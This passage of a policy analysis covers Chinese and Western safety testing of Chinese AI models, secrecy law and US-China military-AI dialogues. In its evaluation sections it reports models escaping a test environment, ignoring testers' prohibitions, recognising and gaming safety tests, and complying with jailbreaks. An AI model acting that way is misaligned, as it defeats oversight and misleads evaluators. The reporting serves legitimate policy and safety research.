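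CAICT relies on companies to register their models for testing, and it works with an industry alliance to attract them. Anonymity is probably one of their conditions for taking part. CAICT has occasionally named a model. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

### One Chinese evaluation in detail

Shanghai AI Laboratory's second report is the best available example of what Chinese testers feel able to publish. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), covers thirteen models that were available by 31 January 2026. Eight came from Chinese companies, including two closed models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

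The cyber test, PACEbench, asks a model to break into simulated computer systems without human help. It has 32 environments of four kinds:

- 17 single machines, each with one publicly known vulnerability (A).
- 7 networks of several machines, some of which mix vulnerable machines with sound ones (B).
- 5 chains, in which the model must take over one machine to reach the next (C).
- 3 targets behind an up-to-date web application firewall, a filter that blocks malicious requests (D).

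Each model controlled the same hacking software and had five attempts at each environment, with at most 80 steps per attempt on the single machines and 150 on the rest. One success in five counted as a pass. The laboratory then weighted the four parts:

$$\text{score} = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D$$

| Model | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
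| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
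| Kimi K2, September version (Moonshot) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

Claude broke into ten of the seventeen single machines. The B networks included machines with no flaw, and most models wasted effort on them. No model finished the hardest chain, although Claude and Gemini took over its first machine.

The report is inconsistent about the firewalls. Three models have a score of 0.33 in the table, or one success out of three, but according to the text no model got past any firewall. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to 0.21, barely ahead of Qwen3-max. A company defending a network would care more about whether its firewall still works than about the ranking. Seed-OSS is also described in the text as the weakest model, although two others scored lower. And scores such as 0.05 cannot come from seven pass-or-fail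 tests, so the laboratory must have given partial credit that its formula leaves out. Foreign scientists could raise these points with the laboratory without asking for anything confidential.

In the other areas, newer reasoning models were more persuasive than earlier ones, and the laboratory's proposed training method cut opinion shifts by up to 62%. When between 1% and 5% of a model's additional training data was flawed, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Agents that built their own memories and tools sometimes picked up unsafe habits, and reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. The laboratory also added a self-replication test in which an agent has few resources and faces shutdown.

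The report's cyber table leaves out three of the thirteen models: Tencent's Hunyuan, Google's Gemma and a smaller Qwen3. DeepSeek is not among the thirteen, though it is on the report's list of model families covered. The laboratory did not update its biology and chemistry tests, and it cut several sections from the published instructions for its hacking agent, including the one on attack methods. Only the cuts to the agent's instructions are obviously a deliberate safety measure. All the models were already public, so the report contains no warning about anything still in development.

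### What foreigners can measure for themselves

Foreign testers can examine an open-weight model without help from anyone in China. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform, and ran them on its own cloud servers without querying Z.ai's service. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used the same openness to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones in cyber capability. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, defines the lag as the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of a closed model that performed about as well. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that would need a specialist with ten years' experience.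 It also tested them on a simulated attack on a company network of about twenty machines without active defenders. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In the long attack it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those of early to mid-2025. It treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. AISI also made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate covers only cyber capability, and AISI says it cannot predict whether open models will match the big jump that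 two closed American models made in April 2026.

American tests cover more subjects, and they provide a check on developers' claims. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its own figures put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and it included some that are not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. CAISI combines the benchmarks into one scale, on which a gap between two models translates into odds of solving a given task:

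$$\frac{\text{odds for model 1}}{\text{odds for model 2}} = 10^{\,\text{gap}/400}$$

GPT-5.5, the best model in that comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about fourteen times better, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI also tests whether models refuse harmful requests. In September 2025, its parent agency reported that the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models (NIST, 2025). GLM-5.2 did better in 2026 and refused most malicious cyber questions, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more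 often than American ones.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company once in ten attempts.

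According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen simulated attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own restricted Mythos model. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has argued for caution about powerful cyber models, so a finding that a rival's freely available model is nearly as dangerous as its own restricted one suits its position. CAISI's parent agency estimated a lag of about four months.

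The table lists developers' disclosures alongside outsiders' findings. A dash means that none of these evaluations gives a result, though someone may still have run a test.

| Model | Developer's own results on dangerous abilities | Outside cyber results | Outside biology results | Outside findings on deception or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests of earlier models, unpublished | Level with a closed model five months older on short tasks (AISI) | — | — |
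| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | — | 32% on ExploitBench; step 17 of 32 in the company attack | — | Broke out of a British test environment (Ding and Anderson) |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | None on cyber, agent security or safeguards | 21–24% on ExploitBench; step 11 of 32 | Answered sensitive questions more often than American models (CAISI) | — |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Scores on two cyber benchmarks | 3 of 13 simulated attacks | — | Reproduced code from memory after testers forbade it (The Straits Times) |
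| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | — | 0.190 on PACEbench | — | — |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | — | 0.153 on PACEbench | — | — |

CAISI reported two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 in separate publications in the same month, so differences of a few points mean little. None of these evaluations cover Xiaomi, which also makes strong open-weight models. Few outsiders test Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, because most evaluators built their tools around OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

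### What the weights do not show

Outside testing works well only once the weights are public. A tester who cannot download a model must use the developer's service, where the developer can watch the test, alter the model or close the account. The British and American institutes published their Kimi K3 results four days before the weights were due and could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The same problem now applies to Alibaba's new flagship. AISI's estimate of the lag compares release dates, so it doesn't cover models that companies in either country have not released.

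Outsiders also cannot use a model's weights to assess a company's internal safeguards, such as who may use an unreleased model and how well the company protects it from theft, or to find out whether an agent misbehaved during training. CAISI warns that its security and safeguard results might differ on the developer's own service, which may have extra filters. GLM-5.2 may therefore be safer for Z.ai's paying customers than CAISI's tests suggest. But the tests overstate the safety of downloaded copies, because CAISI left the model's refusal training in place and a hostile user can remove it.

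The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) describes early signs of this in Chinese models, found by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise argued that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The report is a political document that also calls for an American alternative to Chinese open models, but it has independent support on this point from a team at Fudan University, which reported in 2025 that more capable models are more prone to behave well when they notice an evaluation, according to AI Safety in China (2025). Chinese participants can discuss this problem freely, since Chinese scientists helped to identify it.

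### What stays unpublished, and why

The results that companies file with the government are mostly not public. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a developer registers and submits documents, including its lists of blocked keywords and its evaluation datasets. The national standard for this process, in force since November 2025, names 31 risks in five categories, including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violation of "core socialist values". An early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication, and help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China reports that the drafters removed that passage from the draft standard and did not restore it.

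Foreign scientists would therefore learn little about frontier risks even if the regulator published every filing, so a safety dialogue does not need them. A company may have good legal reasons to withhold its filing, since the keyword lists show in detail what the state wants censored, and the regulator probably treats its own copies as work secrets.

Findings about frontier risks can also reach the government when researchers report them. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped shape Chinese AI policy, says the rules do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI. A developer that reports an alarming result keeps the right to publish it, but would be unwise to do so before officials reply. If the developer stays silent, secrecy law is a plausible reason, especially if the finding concerns weapons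 or critical infrastructure.

Rules that China's industry ministry and two other agencies issued in 2021 limit what cyber testers can share. They forbid anyone to give undisclosed software vulnerabilities to foreigners, except to the product's supplier. If a Chinese model finds a new flaw in an American web browser, the tester may tell the browser's maker but may not show the flaw to a British test institute. Z.ai's ledger does not conflict with this rule if the flaws in it are already public or their details are withheld. The company alerted affected organisations before it released the weights.

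The Commerce Ministry's October proposal on AI exports could make developers more cautious about publishing scores on hacking benchmarks. According to Ding and Anderson, it would prohibit exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and might restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. A high score could then become evidence against the company that published it, so a company's lawyers might advise against releasing one even though it would not be a state secret.

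Companies stay silent about unreleased models mostly because of competition, since rivals could learn from the scores what to expect. Z.ai is also a listed company, so it may have to treat results that could move its share price as inside information, which its staff cannot share privately with foreign scientists. Secrecy law adds a risk, because unpublished results of this kind might count as intelligence, but the company would probably withhold them anyway.

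Developers also have reason to fear how foreigners would use a bad result. American agencies have publicised the weak refusals of Chinese models, and the House committee's report presents the models as a strategic threat. A company that published its own failures would give these critics more evidence.

Secrecy law seems a weak explanation for withholding results on models that are already public. A state-backed laboratory published cyber scores in English for named closed models from Alibaba and ByteDance, and nothing suggests that it got into trouble. Z.ai has also chosen to publish cyber scores.

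Shanghai AI Laboratory published results on biology and chemistry in 2025 and then did not update them. Secrecy law may be part of the reason, because these results are directly relevant to weapons. But good biological tests are also slow and expensive, and Western laboratories withhold the details of theirs too, since a detailed result can help an attacker.

When company engineers say nothing about deception or loss of control at a workshop, the most likely explanation is that their companies have done little testing for them. The filing standard does not ask for such tests, and no rule requires regular red-teaming. The subject is clearly not forbidden, because Chinese universities publish papers on how models deceive their testers and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for self-replication.

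## What can they say about military uses of AI?

A Chinese professor at a foreign workshop can say that humans should control weapons and explain what she means by control, but she can say almost nothing about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses AI. Secrecy law is the main reason for this silence, whereas it is only one of several reasons for silence about chips and commercial models.

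The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes the list of military secrets. A university without defence contracts probably has no copy, so its secrecy office may not be able to tell a professor whether a remark about drones would break the rules.

The penalties are also harsher. Under Article 431 of the Criminal Law, a soldier who gives military secrets to foreigners faces five to ten years in prison, and in serious cases ten years to life or death. Civilians charged under Article 111 can receive a lighter sentence of up to five years. Since 2021 the military chapter of the code has also covered the PLA's civilian employees, so it can apply to a civilian computer scientist at a military academy.

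Article 41 requires firms and institutes to pass an examination and obtain a secrecy qualification before they develop or produce weapons or build classified military facilities. NPC Observer's comparison of the texts shows that the 2010 law already required a review for weapons work and that the 2024 revision added military facilities. Article 42 requires institutions that commission classified work to sign a secrecy agreement with the contractor. The implementing regulations generally restrict the work to Chinese citizens.

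### The defence universities

Much of China's defence research takes place at universities that also teach ordinary undergraduates and publish in English. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which grew out of the military and the arms industry and are run by the industry ministry. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology.

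No university publishes how many of its staff hold secret-related posts or how many of its projects are classified. The nearest substitute is a 2019 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that defence work accounted for about half of the seven universities' research spending. Each year more than 10,000 of their graduates, just under 30% of those who found jobs, went into the defence research sector. These figures suggest that classified work is common in the engineering schools, but they don't show what share of staff do it, because a few expensive programmes could absorb much of the money and not all defence research is classified.

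The PLA also has its own institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha and the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing. Their researchers are soldiers or civilian employees of the armed forces, so a foreign organiser who invites one is dealing with the military.

General universities are harder cases. Tsinghua is not one of the seven, but the Australian study listed it as qualified to do classified research. In 2018 one of its vice-presidents, You Zheng, wrote that the university was building a laboratory for military uses of AI under a project of the Central Military Commission. Tsinghua also employs Andrew Yao, a convenor of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and houses the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which runs the longest-standing US-China dialogue on military AI. Because these are separate parts of a very large university,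 a foreigner who knows only that a speaker is from Tsinghua cannot tell which part she belongs to, and may be too suspicious of her or not careful enough.

### What a civilian colleague can know

Suppose two professors at such a university both work on computer vision. One publishes everything, while the other has a contract to help drones recognise vehicles from the air. Article 21 limits knowledge of a secret to the smallest group that needs it, with members named where possible, and anyone outside the group needs approval from the head of the institution or someone the head has designated. The first professor may know that her colleague has stopped going to foreign conferences, and may guess why. She has no right to know more, and it is safer for her not to ask, because Article 28 forbids unlawfully obtaining or holding classified documents.

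The law restricts access to buildings in the same way. Article 40 bars institutions from opening military zones and other secret sites to outsiders without approval, and the 2024 revision added a requirement to tighten secrecy in the areas around sensitive military facilities. A university can show foreign guests one laboratory while keeping them out of the one next door.

A professor who does only open research may be wrong in good faith if she tells a foreign audience that her university does no military work on drones. If she says she does not know, she is probably telling the truth, but listeners may think she is being evasive.

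Secrecy law also affects who attends. The colleague with the drone contract holds a secret-related post and needs approval to leave China. An American organiser may also hesitate to invite him, because Washington has blacklisted all seven defence universities. Retired officers can take part once their restricted periods end. The Chinese members who speak publicly for the dialogue with Brookings, an American think tank, are mostly scholars of international relations. They can discuss the principle of human control with expertise, but most have probably never tested a weapon.

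### What Chinese speakers say to foreigners

CISS and Brookings have held their Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings had approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum that July. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count fourteen rounds. The delegations met in third countries, and online during the pandemic.

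The organisers explained their aims in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, had feared that two powers building military AI without talking would end up in a conflict that neither wanted. He noted that useful norms on nuclear weapons first developed between the superpowers and then spread. Xiao Qian of CISS said the experts had discussed how systems identify targets, whether they comply with international law, what data they learn from, how safe they are, and how to reduce risk at each stage. She added that tension between the two countries had limited progress.

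All of these questions concern weapons in general. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, gives a reason for staying at that level in the 2026 collection, where he writes that nuclear and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much transparency in the near term. He recommends that the two sides deepen the principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks or technical cooperation. Other CISS meetings have a similar range. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) reports that the centre held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025. At a later seminar with a United Nations researcher, participants discussed how to understand meaningful human control in operations that use AI (CISS (2026)).

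At the United Nations in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend and said that its responsible use mattered for everyone's security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, a Foreign Ministry arms control official explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI. Neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

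The Xiangshan Forum, an annual defence conference in Beijing, brings foreign guests into closer contact with the PLA. Huang, in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*, quotes a retired Chinese major general who thought that robots would spare soldiers' lives but make wars easier to start. The September 2025 forum came two weeks after a Beijing military parade that included unmanned vehicles and drones. Li (2025), in *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*, reports that a Pakistani speaker at the forum commented on the parade. Anyone could photograph the hardware, but photographs do not show whether a drone chooses its own targets, and China published no explanation.

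### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The Brookings dialogue's main written product is a pair of glossaries. American and Chinese experts defined the same kinds of terms separately because they had found that they used the same words differently. Brookings published the American half, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), in August 2024 and added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Progress was slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed twenty AI risk terms and defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

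A comparison with China's position at the UN shows why this can matter. The American glossary uses the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can still override it.

China told the UN weapons talks in 2022 that it would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in their use, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what their makers expected. Foreign analysts commonly read this to mean that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable.

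A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, while a sailor watches and can switch it off, is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. China would not count it as an unacceptable one, because the sailor can stop it. A drone that picks out and attacks a tank by itself, and cannot be called back, is also autonomous by the American definition. But if it attacks only tanks and learns nothing new, it lacks two of the five features in China's definition of an unacceptable weapon. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still build the drone.

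The two texts are not exactly comparable, since the American one defines a category and the Chinese one sets a limit. But an American who heard a Chinese delegate support a ban on "autonomous weapons" could easily think the ban covered the drone. Delegates can explain this misunderstanding from published documents without revealing secrets, which is probably why Chinese participants find definitions so much easier to discuss than systems.

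### What they leave out

The public accounts of these meetings show no Chinese delegate discussing:

- **Systems in use.** They do not say which weapons choose targets by themselves, or which decisions the PLA has handed over to software.
- **Test failures.** It would help both sides to know how often a recognition system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what weather. The figure would also tell an enemy how to fool it.
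- **Incidents.** If a Chinese drone lost contact with its operator and strayed towards a foreign ship, the crew of the ship would like to know that it was a fault.
- **Nuclear command and early warning.** Sun writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, but he does not say what China uses there.

American delegates would also refuse to discuss much of this. Discussing fictional cases could narrow a few of the gaps. For example, an exercise about a drone that loses contact would show whom each side would call. The American glossary's definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" is a useful starting point. It includes cases where a government can no longer tell whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

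### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at their meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, the former American defence official who led the US delegation to the Brookings dialogue, said in the 2025 webinar that the two teams had already agreed on this aim and were proud the presidents had endorsed it.

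He did not claim that the dialogue had caused the endorsement, and there are other possible explanations. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. So the endorsement in Lima was a bigger change for China than for the United States. The dialogue may have made the idea familiar to people who advise the Chinese government, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

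Sun calls the consensus a clear red line and would like other nuclear powers, including Britain and France, to adopt it. Those two had already promised more in the 2022 statement, which covered all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If an early warning system that uses AI reported an incoming attack and a leader had ten minutes to respond, he would comply with the Lima statement by making the decision himself, even if the warning were false.

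For further work, Sun suggests that experts break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, look for the risks at each one, and agree on red lines. They could identify the steps using a generic diagram of a nuclear command system. But setting red lines for real systems would require facts about those systems, so the military secrecy rules would apply again.

### Military decisions, November 2026

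The American account of the Shenzhen meeting rests on Scott Bessent's CNBC interview. The Reuters report that the news site AsiaOne carried quotes him in three versions. He used "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

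These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and two hundred drones then choose their own targets. The general has obeyed the third rule, because a human launched the operation, but he has broken the first, because software decided whom to attack. Whether he has broken the second depends on whether one drone strike counts as a major action.

The first rule would also be stricter than published American policy. According to the glossary, the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a human to approve each target. Bessent is the Treasury secretary and was speaking on television, so his first sentence is weak evidence of a change in military doctrine.

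The Chinese account mentions human control of AI only in general terms. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's sentence about it follows a passage on drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud, so it reads like another area for civilian cooperation.

The Chinese government has stated the principle of human control on its own, but it has not confirmed any agreement with the United States about it. Its November account didn't mention weapons. In March, however, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin had said that human primacy must be upheld in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the American defence department had demanded unrestricted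 use of companies' AI, so he was also criticising Washington.

Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out. Monitoring would be difficult even if both wanted it. From outside, a strike that an officer considered carefully looks the same as one that he approved by reflex. Suppose that a system proposes 300 targets in an hour and two officers approve them:

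$$\frac{2 \times 3600 \text{ seconds}}{300 \text{ targets}} = 24 \text{ seconds per target}$$

A human took part in every decision, but he may not have controlled it. Under the American glossary's definition, meaningful control requires operators who make informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a weapon that its makers have tested and its users have trained with. To check these conditions, an inspector would need the software's logs, the test results and the training records. In China these are military secrets, and American commanders are unlikely to hand over theirs either.

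### Are the talks empty?

Some officials doubt the value of Track II dialogue. Ryan Hass, who worked on China at the White House under President Obama and now directs the China centre at Brookings, says in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) that he has heard scepticism about it both inside government and since he left. Sceptics can point out that the participants command no forces and cannot discuss real systems, and that governments can ignore whatever they agree. After seven years of talks, outsiders know little more about how the PLA uses AI than they could have learned from its own journals. A government could also use such a dialogue to look responsible while it builds whatever it likes.

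R. David Edelman of MIT, a member of the American team, accepts part of this. He says the dialogue rests on mutual interest and the two governments do not trust each other. (Xiao was warmer in 2025, when she said the experts had built understanding and trust among themselves.) He thinks it is useful that governments can deny any connection to the dialogue, because participants can then try out ideas that no official could yet propose. Officials also lack the time, and he doesn't think they will sit through a hundred hours of dialogue on one subject.

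Hass gives the best evidence that preparation matters. He calls the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. A shared vocabulary alone would not have fixed that, but a group that had already compared agendas might have helped. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published a month before the talks, offered help of this kind, but that evidently did not prevent the confusion.

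Dong Ting of CISS told the 2025 webinar that the point of discussing definitions was less to agree than to understand "why we define things differently", according to China Daily. That seems right. If Washington told Beijing during a crisis that a drone was not acting autonomously, Beijing would need to know what Washington meant by "autonomously". A glossary could prevent that kind of misunderstanding with almost no downside.

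But the glossaries have no official status, and the American one states that official policy overrides it. They will help in a crisis only if the officers and diplomats who draft the messages have read them. If the two governments used the definitions in their own AI dialogue, or in the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, that would be good evidence of the glossaries' value, but they have not announced that they will. So the talks are worth the effort, but they are a poor source of information about Chinese weapons.

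### What outsiders read instead

Foreign analysts get most of what they know about the PLA's use of AI from documents that Chinese institutions published for other purposes, such as the procurement notices military units post to find suppliers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 to estimate that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Its 2025 study of almost 3,000 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 showed that many of the winners were private companies and civilian universities.

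Chinese journals and magazines show what officers and engineers are thinking about military AI, and sometimes what they have built. Yuan (2026) cites a January 2026 article in the magazine *Military Digest* on how generative AI could help in future wars. In 2024, Reuters reported on a Chinese paper describing how researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to handle military intelligence. The paper disclosed more than any Chinese delegate could have said at a workshop.

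A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether it worked, and a journal article may describe an ambition rather than an existing capability. The most sensitive contracts never appear in public, because Article 42 requires buyers of classified goods and services to follow the secrecy rules.

Foreign access to Chinese sources has also narrowed. In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off foreign subscribers from some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks' studies of Chinese military technology had helped prompt the wider restrictions on data that year. Some official procurement sites have also become hard to open from abroad. But the Georgetown group could still collect procurement notices from as late as 2024, and Yuan could cite a magazine from January 2026.

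If an organiser brings one of these published documents to a dialogue, foreign participants can discuss it, but a Chinese participant has to be more careful. If the publisher has since taken a notice down, it may be something that should not have been public, and confirming it to foreigners could count as providing intelligence.

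## How does secrecy limit joint research and international scientific reports?

Chinese scientists can take part in a conversation without showing evidence, but contributing to joint papers and scientific reports is harder because other people must be able to check the claims. The most prominent such report is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and the British government publishes it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

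The writers review existing research and run no tests of their own, so Chinese secrecy affects the report mostly before they start work, by keeping results they could have cited from being published.

### Chinese experts in the International AI Safety Report

Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts of the report. According to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, China's nominee in July 2025 was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as one of the writers.

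None of these roles obliges anyone to disclose unpublished information. The panel gives technical feedback, and the independent writing team decides what goes into the report. A Chinese adviser can tell the team that it has missed or misread a paper, but he needs clearance to tell it about an unpublished test at his own institute.

China contributed a government nominee to the 2026 edition, but no Chinese company is among its industry reviewers. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not among the countries the edition names. American companies still reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

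Developers probably matter more for this report. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Their evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks also draws on AI companies' security analyses. Chinese companies had announced hardly anything similar.

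The 2026 edition therefore must contain almost no tests of dangerous abilities run by Chinese companies themselves. DeepSeek kept its frontier-risk results private, and Z.ai published its cyber scores six months after the edition came out. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025 with added material on safety, comes closest to an exception, but its safety tests mostly measured whether the model refused harmful requests. An exact count would depend on whether one included refusal tests, tests by state-backed institutes and Western tests of Chinese models.

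China Daily picked out two pieces of Chinese material from the 2026 edition, the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and voluntary commitments by 17 companies. Both describe what developers should do, and neither contains test results. The frontier-risk benchmark by Tong and colleagues, with Zeng as senior author, appeared in the same month as the edition, too late for the writers to use.

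Bengio and colleagues stress gaps in evidence across the whole field rather than in China in particular. They warn that tests before release have become less reliable because models increasingly recognise them, as Chinese researchers have also found. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition of their report noted that developers generally shared little about their systems before wide release, for commercial and safety reasons.

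Secrecy law is only one possible reason why Chinese evidence is limited. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues, which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them.

### An institute without a laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute both tests models and works with foreign governments. China divides these jobs. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, does not test models itself. It describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*.

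The association has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID and CAICT both belong to the industry ministry. Tsinghua is the contact point for China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports no sign that the institute has its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute began with £50 million a year and has more than a hundred staff.

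Singer and colleagues attribute the network design mainly to domestic politics. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's national institute, and some set up websites that claimed the title. A network let the government avoid choosing between them. It also gave China a seat in international discussions without imposing new tests on Chinese developers, while the leadership's priority was economic growth. Canada, France and India also spread the work across existing organisations. The Chinese network's formal status is vague. Fu Ying wrote that the association had government support, but it is unclear which ministry gave it.

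This structure makes clearance harder, though nothing suggests that secrecy law produced it. If a foreign institute asked CnAISDA for an unpublished CAICT result, Tsinghua could forward the request but presumably could not approve it, because the result belongs to CAICT and may be the industry ministry's work secret. If three members took part in a joint test, each would have to clear its own contribution. A single national institute could make one decision, but it might be more cautious because it would be closer to the government.

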